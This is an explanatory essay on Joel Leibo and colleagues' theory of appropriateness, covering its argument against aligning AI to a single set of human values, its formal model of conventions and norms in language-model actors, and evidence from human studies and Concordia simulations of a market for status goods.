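# The theory of appropriateness: Joel Leibo and colleagues on social norms and AI behavior

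## The argument against aligning AI to one set of human values

The theory of appropriateness is an account of how people judge which behavior suits which situation, and of how AI systems might learn to do the same. It starts from an old question in political philosophy: "how can we live together?" Its recurring example compares two chatbots. A comedy-writing assistant can risk an offensive joke, while a customer-service bot that told the same joke would embarrass its company. The same language model could power both, but people hold it to a different standard in each role, and Leibo and colleagues doubt that any single standard could serve for both.

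*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) is the first and fullest statement of the theory, at more than a hundred pages. The first author, Joel Leibo, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Ten of his thirteen co-authors were also affiliated with Google DeepMind, and the others were from the Mila institute in Quebec, the University of Toronto and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

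An online index, *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers*, lists four follow-ups. The most relevant here is *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, a 2025 essay in which Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues set out their dispute with alignment research. Its six authors state that the opinions are their own and do not represent Google DeepMind or its wider community of safety researchers. The other three are *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (2026), and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), which extends the theory to cover standards of rationality.

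Leibo and colleagues use "appropriateness" to mean what a group's shared standards prescribe or forbid in conduct, speech and dress in a given context. Many of those standards are norms, which a society upholds through a shared habit of approving and disapproving. They want AI systems to be able to recognize which norms apply in a situation and act on them, an ability called normative competence. Their thinking on norms draws heavily on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who has studied how groups sustain law without a central enforcer. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values of its users, its makers or humanity. Leibo and colleagues mainly object to the idea of aligning AI to humanity.

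### The assumption that people would agree

In its simplest form, alignment involves a person who wants something and an AI system that should do it. Leibo and colleagues see a problem with extending this to a whole society. If alignment means serving someone's goal, then aligning AI with humanity seems to require a goal that humanity shares, perhaps one that nobody has yet put into words. Disagreement then looks like a misunderstanding about what everyone already wants deep down.

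In the 2025 essay, Leibo and colleagues call the premise behind this picture the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would converge on one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They call it an axiom because they suspect that people can accept or reject it without affecting the rest of AI safety. They compare it to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, which yields the geometry of a flat plane. Assuming instead that parallel lines meet yields a different but equally consistent geometry, which describes the surface of a sphere.

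Their main example of an idea that relies on the axiom is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as the goal for a superintelligent AI. He defined it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together. The AI would act on that wish and not on what people say they want today. Leibo and colleagues retell a story Yudkowsky used to illustrate the idea. Religious fundamentalists are about to finish the first superintelligence, and they stop to consider what they would say if an atheist were building it. Each side comes to accept the other's arguments and refrains from building its own morality into the machine. Leibo and colleagues think the story reveals CEV's reliance on the axiom, since the two camps turn out to share a single extrapolated volition. But the story could also be read as a truce in which each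 camp holds back from imposing its creed, which is close to what the theory of appropriateness recommends.

The essay borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's distinction between mistake theorists, who treat disagreement in society as error that better information or clearer thinking would correct, and conflict theorists, who treat it as a clash of real interests and values. Leibo and colleagues side with conflict theory, though they use the term more broadly than Alexander does. They regard coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a sophisticated form of mistake theory.

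Leibo and colleagues think that whether people would converge should be studied, not assumed. They read the evidence as showing that many disagreements survive education, information and time to think. They cite psychological work on the different moral foundations of liberals and conservatives and on people's habit of reasoning toward conclusions they already favor. These studies make convergence look less likely but don't rule it out, because they cover actual people in ordinary conditions rather than the imagined people in ideal conditions that CEV concerns.

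Their point about standards of reasoning applies more directly to the ideal case. Communities differ over what counts as a good argument: a repeatable experiment, a deduction from axioms, a sacred text, or the word of elders. Anyone who specifies "ideal reasoning" has to choose among such standards, which Leibo and colleagues call epistemic norms, and so takes a side before the idealized conversation begins. Leibo and colleagues don't assume convergence even on questions of fact. Elsewhere in the same essay, they allow that better information can settle some disagreements, while others stem from incompatible values. These two positions are in some tension, but the case against CEV needs only the more modest claim that some disagreements stem from incompatible values.

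If people do not converge on the same values, Leibo and colleagues argue, societies must hold together through practical ways of handling conflict, such as courts, legislatures, traffic laws and habits of compromise. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together without coming to share values, as long as they follow the legislature's rules. People who lose a dispute may accept the result because they regard the procedure as legitimate, because the state will compel them, because the system serves them on the whole, or out of inertia. Any widely shared AI system also creates losers, since it offers some options and withholds others. Leibo and colleagues want designers to worry about keeping those losers engaged in society as well as about pleasing enough winners. They therefore prefer many AI systems that different communities can customize, under several overlapping authorities.

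They also argue that the concept of alignment is dated. A well-known problem from 2016 concerned a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. Researchers expected to struggle to write a reward function for this common sense. A language model can already infer that a cellphone probably belongs to someone, and a designer can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. This is a fair point about understanding, but a system can interpret an instruction correctly and still not follow it. In the 2024 paper, they also contrast language models, which learn by imitating people, with systems built by reinforcement learning. That contrast is now out of date, because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train language models too.

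### Thick and thin morality

Leibo and colleagues also argue against the fallback of giving AI only the few values that all cultures share. Their argument comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer's 1994 distinction between thick and thin morality. Thick morality is the full set of duties, virtues and ideas of honor or piety that a particular community lives by. Thin morality consists of abstract principles, such as avoiding harm or being fair, that seem to hold everywhere.

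A broad principle like fairness gives little guidance on its own. Some people take it to mean equal shares, while others think shares should depend on need, effort, or rank. An AI system therefore can't work out how to divide something from the mere fact that everyone favors fairness.

Leibo and colleagues, following Walzer, reject the idea that each culture builds its morality on a foundation of thin principles. People grow up inside a thick morality and absorb it whole. Breaking a purely local rule feels as wrong to them as breaking a rule that every society has, and it brings the same punishment, so they cannot easily tell which rules are universal. Designers who write supposedly neutral principles for an AI have the same difficulty, and will carry over assumptions from their own tradition without noticing.

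A separate 2025 essay, *Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems*, makes a similar argument using the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between thin concepts such as "good" and thick ones such as "cruel" or "brave". It criticizes developers for training and testing models for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness while neglecting richer ideas such as dignity and accountability. Leibo commented that the two approaches were compatible, although the essay calls for a thicker kind of alignment and his group would rather not use the word "alignment".

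The image of the quilt comes from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt" and contrasted it with getting a clearer view of something true and deep. Leibo and colleagues turn the contrast into two characters, an astronomer who searches for the true structure of human values and a tailor who stitches together whatever cloth is at hand. They draw even more on Rorty's pragmatism, which holds that people should judge a theory by its usefulness and not by whether it describes how things really are. They apply this standard to their own model of the human mind. It also limits their case against CEV, because it lets them argue that CEV is unhelpful but gives them no grounds for calling it false.

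### How this differs from pluralistic alignment

Some alignment researchers already take moral diversity seriously, in work called pluralistic alignment. According to Leibo and colleagues, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguished several forms of it. In "Overton" pluralism, a model gives an answer that covers the range of acceptable views. A model can also let each user steer it toward a perspective, or vary its answers so that together they reflect a population's views. In "jury" pluralism, many people contribute preferences to a process that may still produce one compromise answer.

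Researchers have built systems that take this approach. In one experiment, participants in a small economic game voted on policies for redistributing money, and a learning system trained on simulated votes found a policy that won majorities among new participants. In another, a language model drafted statements meant to express a group's position and revised them in response to members' criticisms.

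Leibo and colleagues argue that these methods all gather preferences and combine them into a single choice. They consider the name "jury pluralism" a telling error, because courts instruct jurors to apply the law to the facts regardless of their personal preferences. People accept a verdict because they accept the procedure, and Leibo and colleagues think this kind of legitimacy may do more for social stability than a better method of adding up preferences. They also note that most of this work aims to make one AI represent many views. If there were many AI systems under different authorities, people could choose one that suited them, and making a single AI represent everyone would be less pressing.

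The two positions are closer than this suggests. A model that users can steer could supply much of the variety Leibo and colleagues want, and they allow that many specialized systems might branch off from one general model. They write that the provider of the base model would maintain "fundamental safety guardrails", which someone would still have to choose for everyone. However, personal steering doesn't help a society tolerate a whole subgroup that larger groups find unacceptable, which is harder than tolerating one eccentric person with an eccentric assistant.

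Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues make perhaps the most similar argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They too reject preferences as the target, and propose that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant. But they keep the word "alignment" and want the people affected to negotiate and agree on those standards. Leibo's group puts less weight on agreement because they think a society can function with rules that many of its members merely tolerate.

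### Objections and replies

Leibo and colleagues also posted the 2025 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, and readers there objected at once to how it described their views. One wrote that few rationalists think people must agree on values, and that CEV is about acting where human values already cohere. Yudkowsky's definition supports this reader's point about CEV, because it restricts the AI to cases "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". CEV needs only enough agreement to give the AI something to do, which is less than convergence on a single ethics.

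Leibo replied that someone has to measure where values cohere, and will do so with the concepts of a particular culture. To people in another culture, the result will look like coherence imposed from outside. He granted that this objection applies only to practical versions of CEV, but added that the abstract idea does nothing until someone puts it into practice. Another reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI catastrophe are not searching for an objective morality, and think the hard part is getting any human goal into a machine. Leibo answered that they may have assumed, without noticing, that the two tasks are the same. That is possible, but he offered no evidence of how many researchers assume this, and the critics seem to have the stronger argument on this point.

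A third reader, who expected superhuman AI before 2028, complained that talk of making chatbots polite missed the danger. Leibo replied that rudeness is only the form of inappropriate behavior that people meet most often now. He said the same kind of failure will do far more damage as people hand AI systems more decisions, and he did not think his theory implied a smaller range of possible harms than other theories do.

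Leibo and colleagues seem to have expected the charge of relativism more than any other objection. If every morality is one among many, it is hard to see how anyone could condemn another. They answer that whether a society holds together depends on how it learns, adapts and settles conflicts, whatever its values, and that people can study these processes rigorously. They call this pragmatism in the face of many values. On this view, the condemnation of war crimes is a principle that particular political systems defend because it protects coexistence. This explains how a pluralist society can have firm rules, but it does not answer the reader who wrote that some things are "just moral atrocities full stop", and who would oppose, rather than compromise with, a community that held such practices dear.

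Leibo and colleagues state that "appropriate" does not map onto "morally good", and they cite norms that upheld slavery as an example. They also cite research by Babcock and colleagues, which found that women volunteer more often than men for thankless tasks at work, are asked to do them more often, and say yes more often when asked. Leibo and colleagues had just used some of these tasks, such as doing a fair share of administrative chores, as examples of appropriateness having good effects.

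Leibo and colleagues reply that norms change. Rosa Parks publicly broke a norm to weaken it, and people often demand reform because of their sense of who they are and what is fitting for them. This is an accurate description of how norms change, but it gives no standard by which Parks was right and her opponents wrong. An AI system with perfect normative competence in a slave society would have learned the norms of slavery. Leibo and colleagues would let communities shape their AI systems only within "broader societal constraints", which doesn't help when the broader society is at fault. A universal norm against harm would help, but in 2024 they declined to say whether one exists. By 2025 they were somewhat more skeptical, and wrote that other scholars had already rebutted the psychologist Elliot Turiel's view that concern for harm and equality arises in moral development everywhere.

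Leibo and colleagues accept the importance of stopping AI from killing everyone, which many people describe as the purpose of alignment, but they deny that this aim is neutral. Although survival looks like the best candidate for a value that everyone shares, they argue that turning it into a plan requires people to decide what to sacrifice now, which parts of human life to preserve and who should pay. Any country or company can hope to benefit while others bear the expense. Money spent on reducing the risk also can't be spent on treating the sick. They observe in their 2024 paper that most societies will tolerate a subculture with unusual fears, but this doesn't mean they will invest in addressing those fears.

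All this shows that people disagree about how much to spend on safety, not about wanting to live. Nearly everyone could accept a rule against AI systems killing everyone while still disagreeing about how to fund it. One LessWrong reader quoted Yudkowsky as saying that he asks for no more than this and already thinks it is too hard. The same reader remarked that a superintelligence that kept following human norms when nobody could punish it would not be very different from one that held a bare minimum of human values.

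Living together may itself be a universal value. A reader of the essay raised a similar point when he asked whether Leibo and colleagues were really after "a global thin morality" that would limit conflict between groups. They treat stable coexistence as a precondition for flourishing, and describe the procedures that protect it as widely held but historically contingent rather than timelessly true. This suggests a partial answer, which a pragmatist can accept. But they also argue that survival is not a neutral goal, citing research on people who put sacred values above it, and such people may well put those values above peace with their neighbors too.

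## The formal model of conventions, sanctions and norms

The theory's account of individual behavior starts from three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does such a person do here? The questions come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who called this way of deciding the logic of appropriateness. In *The logic of appropriateness*, they describe people as following rules that seem natural, rightful and expected for someone in their role. They contrast this with a logic of consequences, in which people choose by comparing likely results. The political scientist Kjell Goldmann objected that the two logics overlap heavily and that it was hard to tell whether they were theories, perspectives or ideal types. A 2007 post on the blog Organizations and Markets, also titled *The Logic of Appropriateness*, endorsed his criticism.

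Leibo and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure that a computer can run. A language model answers the three questions in turn, each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next question, and the last answer is the action. They consider it useful to model human decisions as if people silently asked themselves these questions, without supposing that people actually do.

### How an actor chooses an action

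The model's actors perceive and act only through text. Much like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game, a simulated world sends each actor a description of what is happening and updates after the actors reply, but it awards them no points.

Each observation goes into the actor's global workspace, which holds whatever the actor currently perceives, recalls and infers. The actor then searches its memory for the record that best matches a query, such as "Alice in Rome in 2024", and copies that record into the workspace. It can also ask the language model summary questions, such as how Alice is feeling, and add the answers. Once the workspace is complete, the language model generates an action. The actor then stores a record of the whole episode in memory, where later searches may find it.

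Leibo and colleagues call the rule for choosing the action the policy:

aₜ ~ p( · | φ(zₜ) )

Here aₜ is the action at time t, and zₜ is everything in the workspace just before the actor acts. The function φ turns zₜ into a prompt that ends with a question such as "What does Alice do next?" The language model, p, assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the prompt. The dot stands for those continuations, the vertical bar means "given", and the tilde means that the actor draws its action at random according to the probabilities. Memory does not appear in the formula, so a record can affect the action only if the actor has already retrieved it.

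Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also recalls that her friend Bob has just asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A remembered rule against eating apples would have the same effect, but she would also recall it on other occasions, while Bob's request matters only now. His request makes a different continuation more likely, and the model has no step in which Alice weighs the pleasure of the apple against annoying Bob.

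In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) add a version with a plate instead of the banana. Alice doesn't need a memory that plates are inedible, because a model trained on human text would hardly ever predict that someone eats one. This knowledge is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Memories can move there through repetition, which Leibo and colleagues call consolidation, after its counterpart in neuroscience. A child may at first remember particular occasions when someone said that Paris is the capital of France. Eventually she can name the capital without recalling any of them, and deleting those memories would no longer change her answer.

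### Conventions and the memory-editing test

A convention is a pattern of behavior that people reproduce mainly because others have done so before. Leibo and colleagues take this definition from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. One of their examples is saying "hello" when answering the phone. The caller needs to know that somebody is listening, but almost any word would do. People can also reproduce a pattern without copying it, as manufacturers do when they carry on a standard for thread sizes by making nuts to fit existing bolts.

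To state this formally, they first define two expressions as having similar meanings in a context if swapping one for the other changes the network's predictions by less than a small amount, ε. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

The test for a convention is to imagine replacing the greeting with "duck duck duck" in all of an actor's memories of people saying "hello" or something similar. The actor is sensitive to convention if it is then less likely to say "hello" than it was before the edit, and also less likely to say "hello" than "duck duck duck". A fuller version edits only memories from the relevant context, and requires the new greeting to become more likely as the share of edited memories grows. The smallest share that raises the new greeting's probability above a chosen threshold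 measures how much precedent it would take to replace the old one.

This test does not separate conventions from skills that people learn from one another. Leibo and colleagues' verbal definition excludes behavior that people reproduce because it works better than the alternatives or because they know no other way, but the equations contain no such condition. If an apprentice carpenter's memories were edited so that everyone she had watched held the chisel differently, she would probably adopt the new grip, and so pass the test for following a convention. But she would switch even if she cared only about results, because the edit leaves her memories of the results in place, and she would remember the new grip producing the sound joints that came from the old one. A better test would let the actor try the new behavior afterwards. A carpenter whose joints kept failing would presumably go back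 to the old grip, but someone who said "duck duck duck" would have no reason to stop while everyone else was saying it.

Conversely, the test could miss some of the most deeply ingrained conventions. If Alice's habit of saying "hello" has moved into the network's weights, editing her memories should leave it largely intact, just as it would leave her knowledge of Paris. Leibo and colleagues recognize that some conventions work through the weights, but their edit changes only memories. Retraining the network on altered experiences would fix this, though it would complicate the definition.

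Leibo and colleagues extend the test to groups by treating a group as one large actor. The probability that everyone plays their part is the product of the individual probabilities. If 20 people each play their part with probability 0.99, all of them do so about 82% of the time. With probability 0.95, all of them do so only about 36% of the time. A pattern with several steps is even more likely to fail. If 20 people are each 99% reliable at each step, they get through ten steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time.

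Leibo and colleagues point out that many slightly different actions can count as playing one's part, which raises each person's probability of doing so. To show how fragile joint behavior can be, they describe a person who doesn't know how to act in the London Underground and steps onto the tracks. Most conventions are less fragile. If one guest in 20 fails to say hello, the other greetings still work. Multiplying the individual probabilities suits joint actions that a single mistake can ruin, but it is too strict for much of what people ordinarily call convention.

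### Sanctions and norms

A sanction is any word or act that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. The formal test again involves editing an actor's memory, this time by adding to a memory of somebody doing something a record that someone else disapproved. The actor is sensitive to that sanction if the added record makes the actor less likely to do the same thing. For approval, the record must make the actor more likely to do it.

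People can learn from a sanction just by hearing about it, because the person in the memory can be anyone. If Bob tells Alice that the prime minister has behaved disgracefully, his remark enters her memory and can affect what she later does or condemns, even though the prime minister never hears it. In standard reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learner receives a numerical reward for its own actions.

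The last element is scope, the set of people who reproduce a convention. A family's habit of washing their hands when they get home has a narrow scope. A convention that extends to strangers across a whole society, such as disapproval of littering, has generic scope.

Leibo and colleagues call choosing one action over another in a given context normative when at least one sanctioning convention of generic scope encourages that choice or discourages the alternative. The behavior need not be conventional, as long as the approval or disapproval is. Skillful woodworking, for instance, earns conventional praise, but carpenters work that way because it makes sturdy furniture. Driving on the correct side of the road is both a norm and a convention, while the thread size of a bolt can be a convention without anyone disapproving of other sizes. Friends also develop standards, such as a habit of trading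 mock insults, but Leibo and colleagues reserve the word "norm" for standards that bind strangers.

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that a population of the actors in their model will tend to keep an established norm, and that newcomers will adopt the norms they find. They have not proved either conjecture. They argue that norms are stable because each act of disapproval discourages violations and also sets a precedent for disapproving next time. Newcomers who witness these acts learn first to comply and later to enforce.

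Both feedback loops are plausible, but the definitions require only that a sanction make an act less likely, by any amount. If people sanctioned rarely, or if each sanction had little effect, a norm could fade. Newcomers also have to recognize disapproval. Leibo and colleagues describe how the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to give stronger and stronger ones. The conjecture about newcomers assumes that they understand local sanctions and have a network similar to everyone else's, which is least likely for people from another culture.

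### Explicit and implicit norms

Explicit norms are those people can state in agreed words, such as laws and proverbs. Implicit norms are those people apply but cannot state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Leibo and colleagues connect this difference to the two places where their model keeps knowledge. An explicit norm works through the context. The actor retrieves it from memory into the workspace, as a person recalls the rules when playing a card game for the first time. An implicit norm is already in the network's weights, so the actor does not need to recall it. With enough practice, an explicit norm can become implicit.

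Explicit and implicit norms can conflict. Suppose a road has a posted speed limit of 65 mph, but other drivers expect everyone to do 75. The definition of a norm requires only one pattern of approval, and each speed has one, so both can be normative at once. The same driver might do 65 when she thinks of herself as law-abiding, and 75 when she is in a hurry or someone honks at her. In such conflicts, Leibo and colleagues expect that people will usually follow the implicit norm in private, but will follow the law where punishment is likely and severe enough.

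The example also shows that the distinction is not sharp. Anyone can say "75 on this road" as easily as "65", although drivers might not agree on an exact figure for every kind of weather and traffic. Experienced drivers also keep to the correct side of the road without recalling the law, though any of them could state it. That norm is explicit by definition but works in the way that only implicit norms do in the model. Leibo and colleagues allow that many norms have both kinds of support, but this means that whether people can put a norm into words only roughly indicates how it guides their behavior.

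### What one shared network leaves out

For most of the formal work, Leibo and colleagues assume that everyone in a culture has the same network, so that people differ only in their memories. In 2026, they describe the shared network as an average of individual ones, and suggest that a language model trained on enough of a culture's text can usually stand in for it. They restrict the assumption of a shared network to adults who share a culture and language and are in familiar situations. In the 2024 paper, they add that the networks need only be close enough, not identical.

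An average network can still fail to describe any individual. Suppose half the people in a town always greet strangers with a handshake and the other half always bow. The average network would give each person an even chance of doing either, unless something in that person's memory determined which one. The problem is worse for implicit norms, because the theory locates them in the network's weights, so people who share a network also share its implicit norms. This is an odd starting point for a theory in which lasting disagreement is normal.

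The shared network also leaves out biological differences between people. In the comments on the 2025 essay *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, a reader gave the example of fetal alcohol syndrome, which can make someone unusually ill-tempered even though no norm requires it. Leibo conceded that it was unclear how his theory could model this, but said that the rational-actor theory has the same problem and that he still considers his own more useful.

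Another reader argued that biology helps determine whose norms people adopt. Hunters may see that the animals they kill follow norms, but they feel no urge to adopt them. The memory-editing test counts precedents equally, regardless of the actor. If some people's examples matter more than others', the network must weight them differently, and the theory does not explain how it came to do so.

### Explaining behavior without reward

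The actors in this model have no utility or reward, the single quantity that many theories of choice in economics and reinforcement learning assume people try to maximize. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behavior and that reward theories are general enough to fit the facts, but they claim that their own theory fits the same facts more simply.

Leibo and colleagues imagine a workspace containing the statement that the goal of a game is to maximize a score, followed by the state of play and a question about what to do next. A sufficiently powerful network would continue the text with the best move, so the theory can reproduce whatever a reward theory predicts. But a network that powerful could equally well imitate a player who ignored the score. The theory therefore predicts little about behavior until someone specifies a particular network and what is in the workspace.

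Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than reward theories because both kinds need something like a language model to supply common sense, but a reward theory also needs a reward function. They compare reward functions to epicycles, the extra circles Ptolemy used to make his model of the planets fit observations. They also argue that reward theories cannot easily explain where tastes come from, because these theories start from preferences.

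Leibo gives the example of someone who grew up hearing rock music at home and going to concerts with friends. When she considers what kind of person she is, she concludes from these memories that she likes rock, so she plays it. Her preference results from her past behavior. Reward theorists can account for such cases, for instance by having a slow evolutionary process set the preferences that guide faster learning, but Leibo and colleagues consider this a further complication. Leibo and colleagues (2026) also criticize inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behavior. The method normally assumes that the function stays the same, so it has trouble with someone who moves from rock to electronic music.

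Some readers have suspected that words such as "encourage" and "sanction" reintroduce reward under another name. Leibo and colleagues reply that anyone could translate their concepts into the language of reward, but that this would be "like giving a complicated answer to a simple question".

The theory is simpler if one counts mechanisms, since it has only one. But that mechanism is a network with a vast number of weights, trained on an enormous record of people pursuing food, money and status. Alice's hunger leads her to eat because hungry people in the training text usually eat. A reward theorist has to state the assumption that food is valuable to a hungry person, which lets critics examine it, while this model leaves the same assumption implicit in the weights.

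The reply that reward theories also need such a network is fair when the rival is a reward-seeking agent that uses language. It does not apply to the small games that economists use to study norms, which may contain a handful of payoffs and no network. Leibo and colleagues object that slight changes to the payoffs can transform the results, and that modelers have little basis for choosing them. That is a real weakness, but anyone who builds a model with language-model actors also has to choose a network, a set of memories and the wording of the questions. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that because their theory starts with actors who already know their culture, it explains less about how culture began or how people's minds develop before they acquire it.

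### Rationality as a norm

The 2026 paper treats even rational choice as something people learn. An actor can ask what its options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues regard this as one decision procedure among many, and say that particular communities teach and enforce it. For example, economists reject papers that violate the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who skips the cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble.

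They explain careful thinking in a similar way. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents. To reach the right answer, five cents, the actor usually has to produce several steps, one after another, in the workspace. On this view, working through the steps is a habit that some people have learned to use when two answers compete, rather than a separate rational system correcting the quick answer.

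This answers part of Goldmann's complaint that the logics of appropriateness and consequences overlap, since we should expect some overlap if calculating consequences is sometimes the appropriate thing to do. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any calculation could count as what a person in that role does. Learning a method from one's community also doesn't make it merely a local custom. Engineers teach one another how to calculate loads, but a bridge built on bad calculations may fall down even if the profession approves of them. Leibo and colleagues accept that successful predictions can reinforce a standard of reasoning, so which standards last depends partly on the physical world.

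Their main evidence that experts can do without rational calculation is a study of Hadza bow makers by Harris and colleagues. The Hadza get most of their meat by hunting with these bows, but expert makers did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design. Most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". Leibo and colleagues conclude that the makers do what a master bow maker does rather than reason from the physics of bows. The remarks are weak support for this conclusion, because the theory itself holds that people often make up their reasons after they act. The gaps in the makers' knowledge are better evidence, but they show only that the makers did not work from a full understanding of bows. A maker could still have tried small changes and kept the ones that shot well.

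## Evidence from human studies and from Concordia simulations

Nearly all the human research that Leibo and colleagues cite, including Harris and colleagues' study of the Hadza bow makers, predates the theory of appropriateness, and none of the researchers designed their studies to test it. Leibo and colleagues use this work to establish five regularities that they think a theory of norms must explain. Norms depend on context, their content is often arbitrary, people usually follow them automatically, they can change quickly, and people uphold them through sanctions. The studies can show that these regularities are real, but showing that pattern completion produces them would take a different kind of experiment.

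### Five regularities in human behavior

Context dependence is the easiest regularity for the model to explain, because whatever the actor notices about a situation goes into the workspace from which it acts. The largest relevant study is the Moral Machine experiment by Awad and colleagues (2018), which asked people around the world whom an autonomous vehicle should spare when it cannot save everyone. In about 40 million decisions, people generally favored humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied between cultures. The dilemmas are rare emergencies, and Leibo and colleagues suspect that people handle them differently from everyday choices. The study also covers only culture, while the theory treats a person's role as part of the context too. For example, someone may joke about their own father's faults but take offense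 when a friend agrees too heartily.

Leibo and colleagues explain that norms can be arbitrary because, in the model, a pattern of approval doesn't have to be useful or fair for people to copy it. Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, cite an experiment by Horner and Whiten (2005) in which an adult opened a puzzle box, adding steps that did nothing. Chimpanzees skipped the useless steps, but children copied every one. Kenward (2012) found that preschoolers also treat such steps as rules and try to make other people follow them. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that some norms, such as those essential to cooperation, are probably not arbitrary. The model does little to explain why those norms appear in so many societies.

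The model explains automaticity by measuring mental effort as the number of completions an actor needs before acting. Lowering one's voice indoors takes a single, very likely completion. In 2001, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt described how people react to a story about an adult brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, using contraception. Most people condemn the pair immediately, and many still do after running out of reasons. Haidt's example shows that judgment can come before justification, a claim many theories of the mind would accept.

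Leibo and colleagues see a study by Kahan and colleagues (2017) as a problem for theories in which a careful, rational system corrects a quick, careless one. Participants read a table of results that seemed at first to support one conclusion but, after some arithmetic, supported the opposite. The table described a skin cream for some participants and a gun ban for others. When the correct answer went against people's politics, being good with numbers could help them explain it away. In Leibo and colleagues' model, a political identity in the workspace steers each further step of reasoning. A reward theorist can also explain the result, since a wrong answer about gun control does a participant no harm, while disagreeing with political allies can do a lot.

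On this theory, norms can change quickly because each person who switches sets a precedent for the next. Centola and colleagues (2018) had groups of people settle on a convention in a coordination game and then added a minority committed to an alternative. Once the minority reached about 25% of the group, the rest adopted its convention. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) cites estimates from outside the laboratory that range from 0.3% for some changes in language to between 30% and 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership. The theory defines such a threshold but does not predict its size, so all these figures are compatible with it.

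The evidence on sanctions includes a 2014 study by Mathew and Boyd, who told Turkana herders in East Africa about imaginary warriors on a cattle raid. The herders were more willing to punish a coward or a deserter than a warrior who merely lacked skill. However, Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the link between norms and sanctions follows from their definition of a norm, so finding it cannot count as a successful prediction.

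Reward-based theories also fit many of these facts. A game theorist, for example, can treat an arbitrary convention as one of several stable outcomes of a game. The human studies therefore give little reason to prefer either kind of theory.

### How Concordia works

Most of the new evidence comes from simulations in Concordia, Google DeepMind's open-source software for simulating groups of language-model agents. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia a year before the theory of appropriateness and based its agents on March and Olsen's three questions. Each agent consists of components that handle such things as its plans, money or sense of identity. Each component holds a short statement in English, which it updates by searching the agent's memory, prompting the language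 model or running ordinary code. For example, a hunger component can count the calories the agent has eaten.

Suppose Alice has $50 and sees a $200 coat. This observation enters her memory, and her components update their statements, which now include that she is in a shop and that she wants to look smart for dinner. The software combines these statements into a prompt for the language model to generate Alice's next action. The output is that she buys the coat, but this counts only as an attempt. The game master, which also uses a language model, checks the attempt against its exact record of everyone's money and rejects the purchase. It then records the event and describes it to Alice and anyone else who could have seen it. If Bob was standing behind her in the queue, he now has a memory of the event that may affect what he does on his next turn.

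The components' statements correspond to the theory's global workspace, and the final question to the language model corresponds to its policy. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, describe a second version in which researchers also build the game master from components. Agents can act in turn, all at once or whenever they like. Each agent has exactly one acting component, which turns all the gathered information into an action. Researchers can replace this component without changing the rest of the agent.

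This flexibility means that the theory's actor is only one of many that Concordia can run. A researcher could instead give agents a component that imitates an economist's rational actor, or one that learns from rewards. A realistic simulation is therefore evidence for the theory only if the theory's actors match human behavior better than some alternative does.

### A simulated market for status symbols

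Cross and colleagues use Concordia to study how objects become status symbols. A common explanation is costly signaling, in which an expensive watch is a reliable sign of wealth because a poor person could not easily afford one. Cross and colleagues object that this does not explain why a society settles on neckties rather than sashes. They propose that people want status goods because they have seen people like themselves wear and praise them. They hypothesize that memories of other people's status goods make an agent more likely to buy its own.

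Cross and colleagues created 50 agents with invented life stories set in Los Angeles and starting cash ranging from about $500 to more than $100,000. All the agents ran on Gemma 3, a Google language model with 27 billion parameters. On each of five simulated days, the agents traded food, clothing, gadgets and accessories in five market rounds. They then experienced three everyday events and went on a date with someone new. At the start, each agent read a description of its partner that included one item the partner was wearing. The pair talked for 80 turns, and both remembered the date when the market reopened. In the control condition, the agents only traded. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

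| Condition | Status goods as a share of purchases | Status goods as a share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 21% | 12% |
| Dates | 35% | 31% |
| Dates, with prices fixed | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, no dates | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, dates | 29% | 33% |

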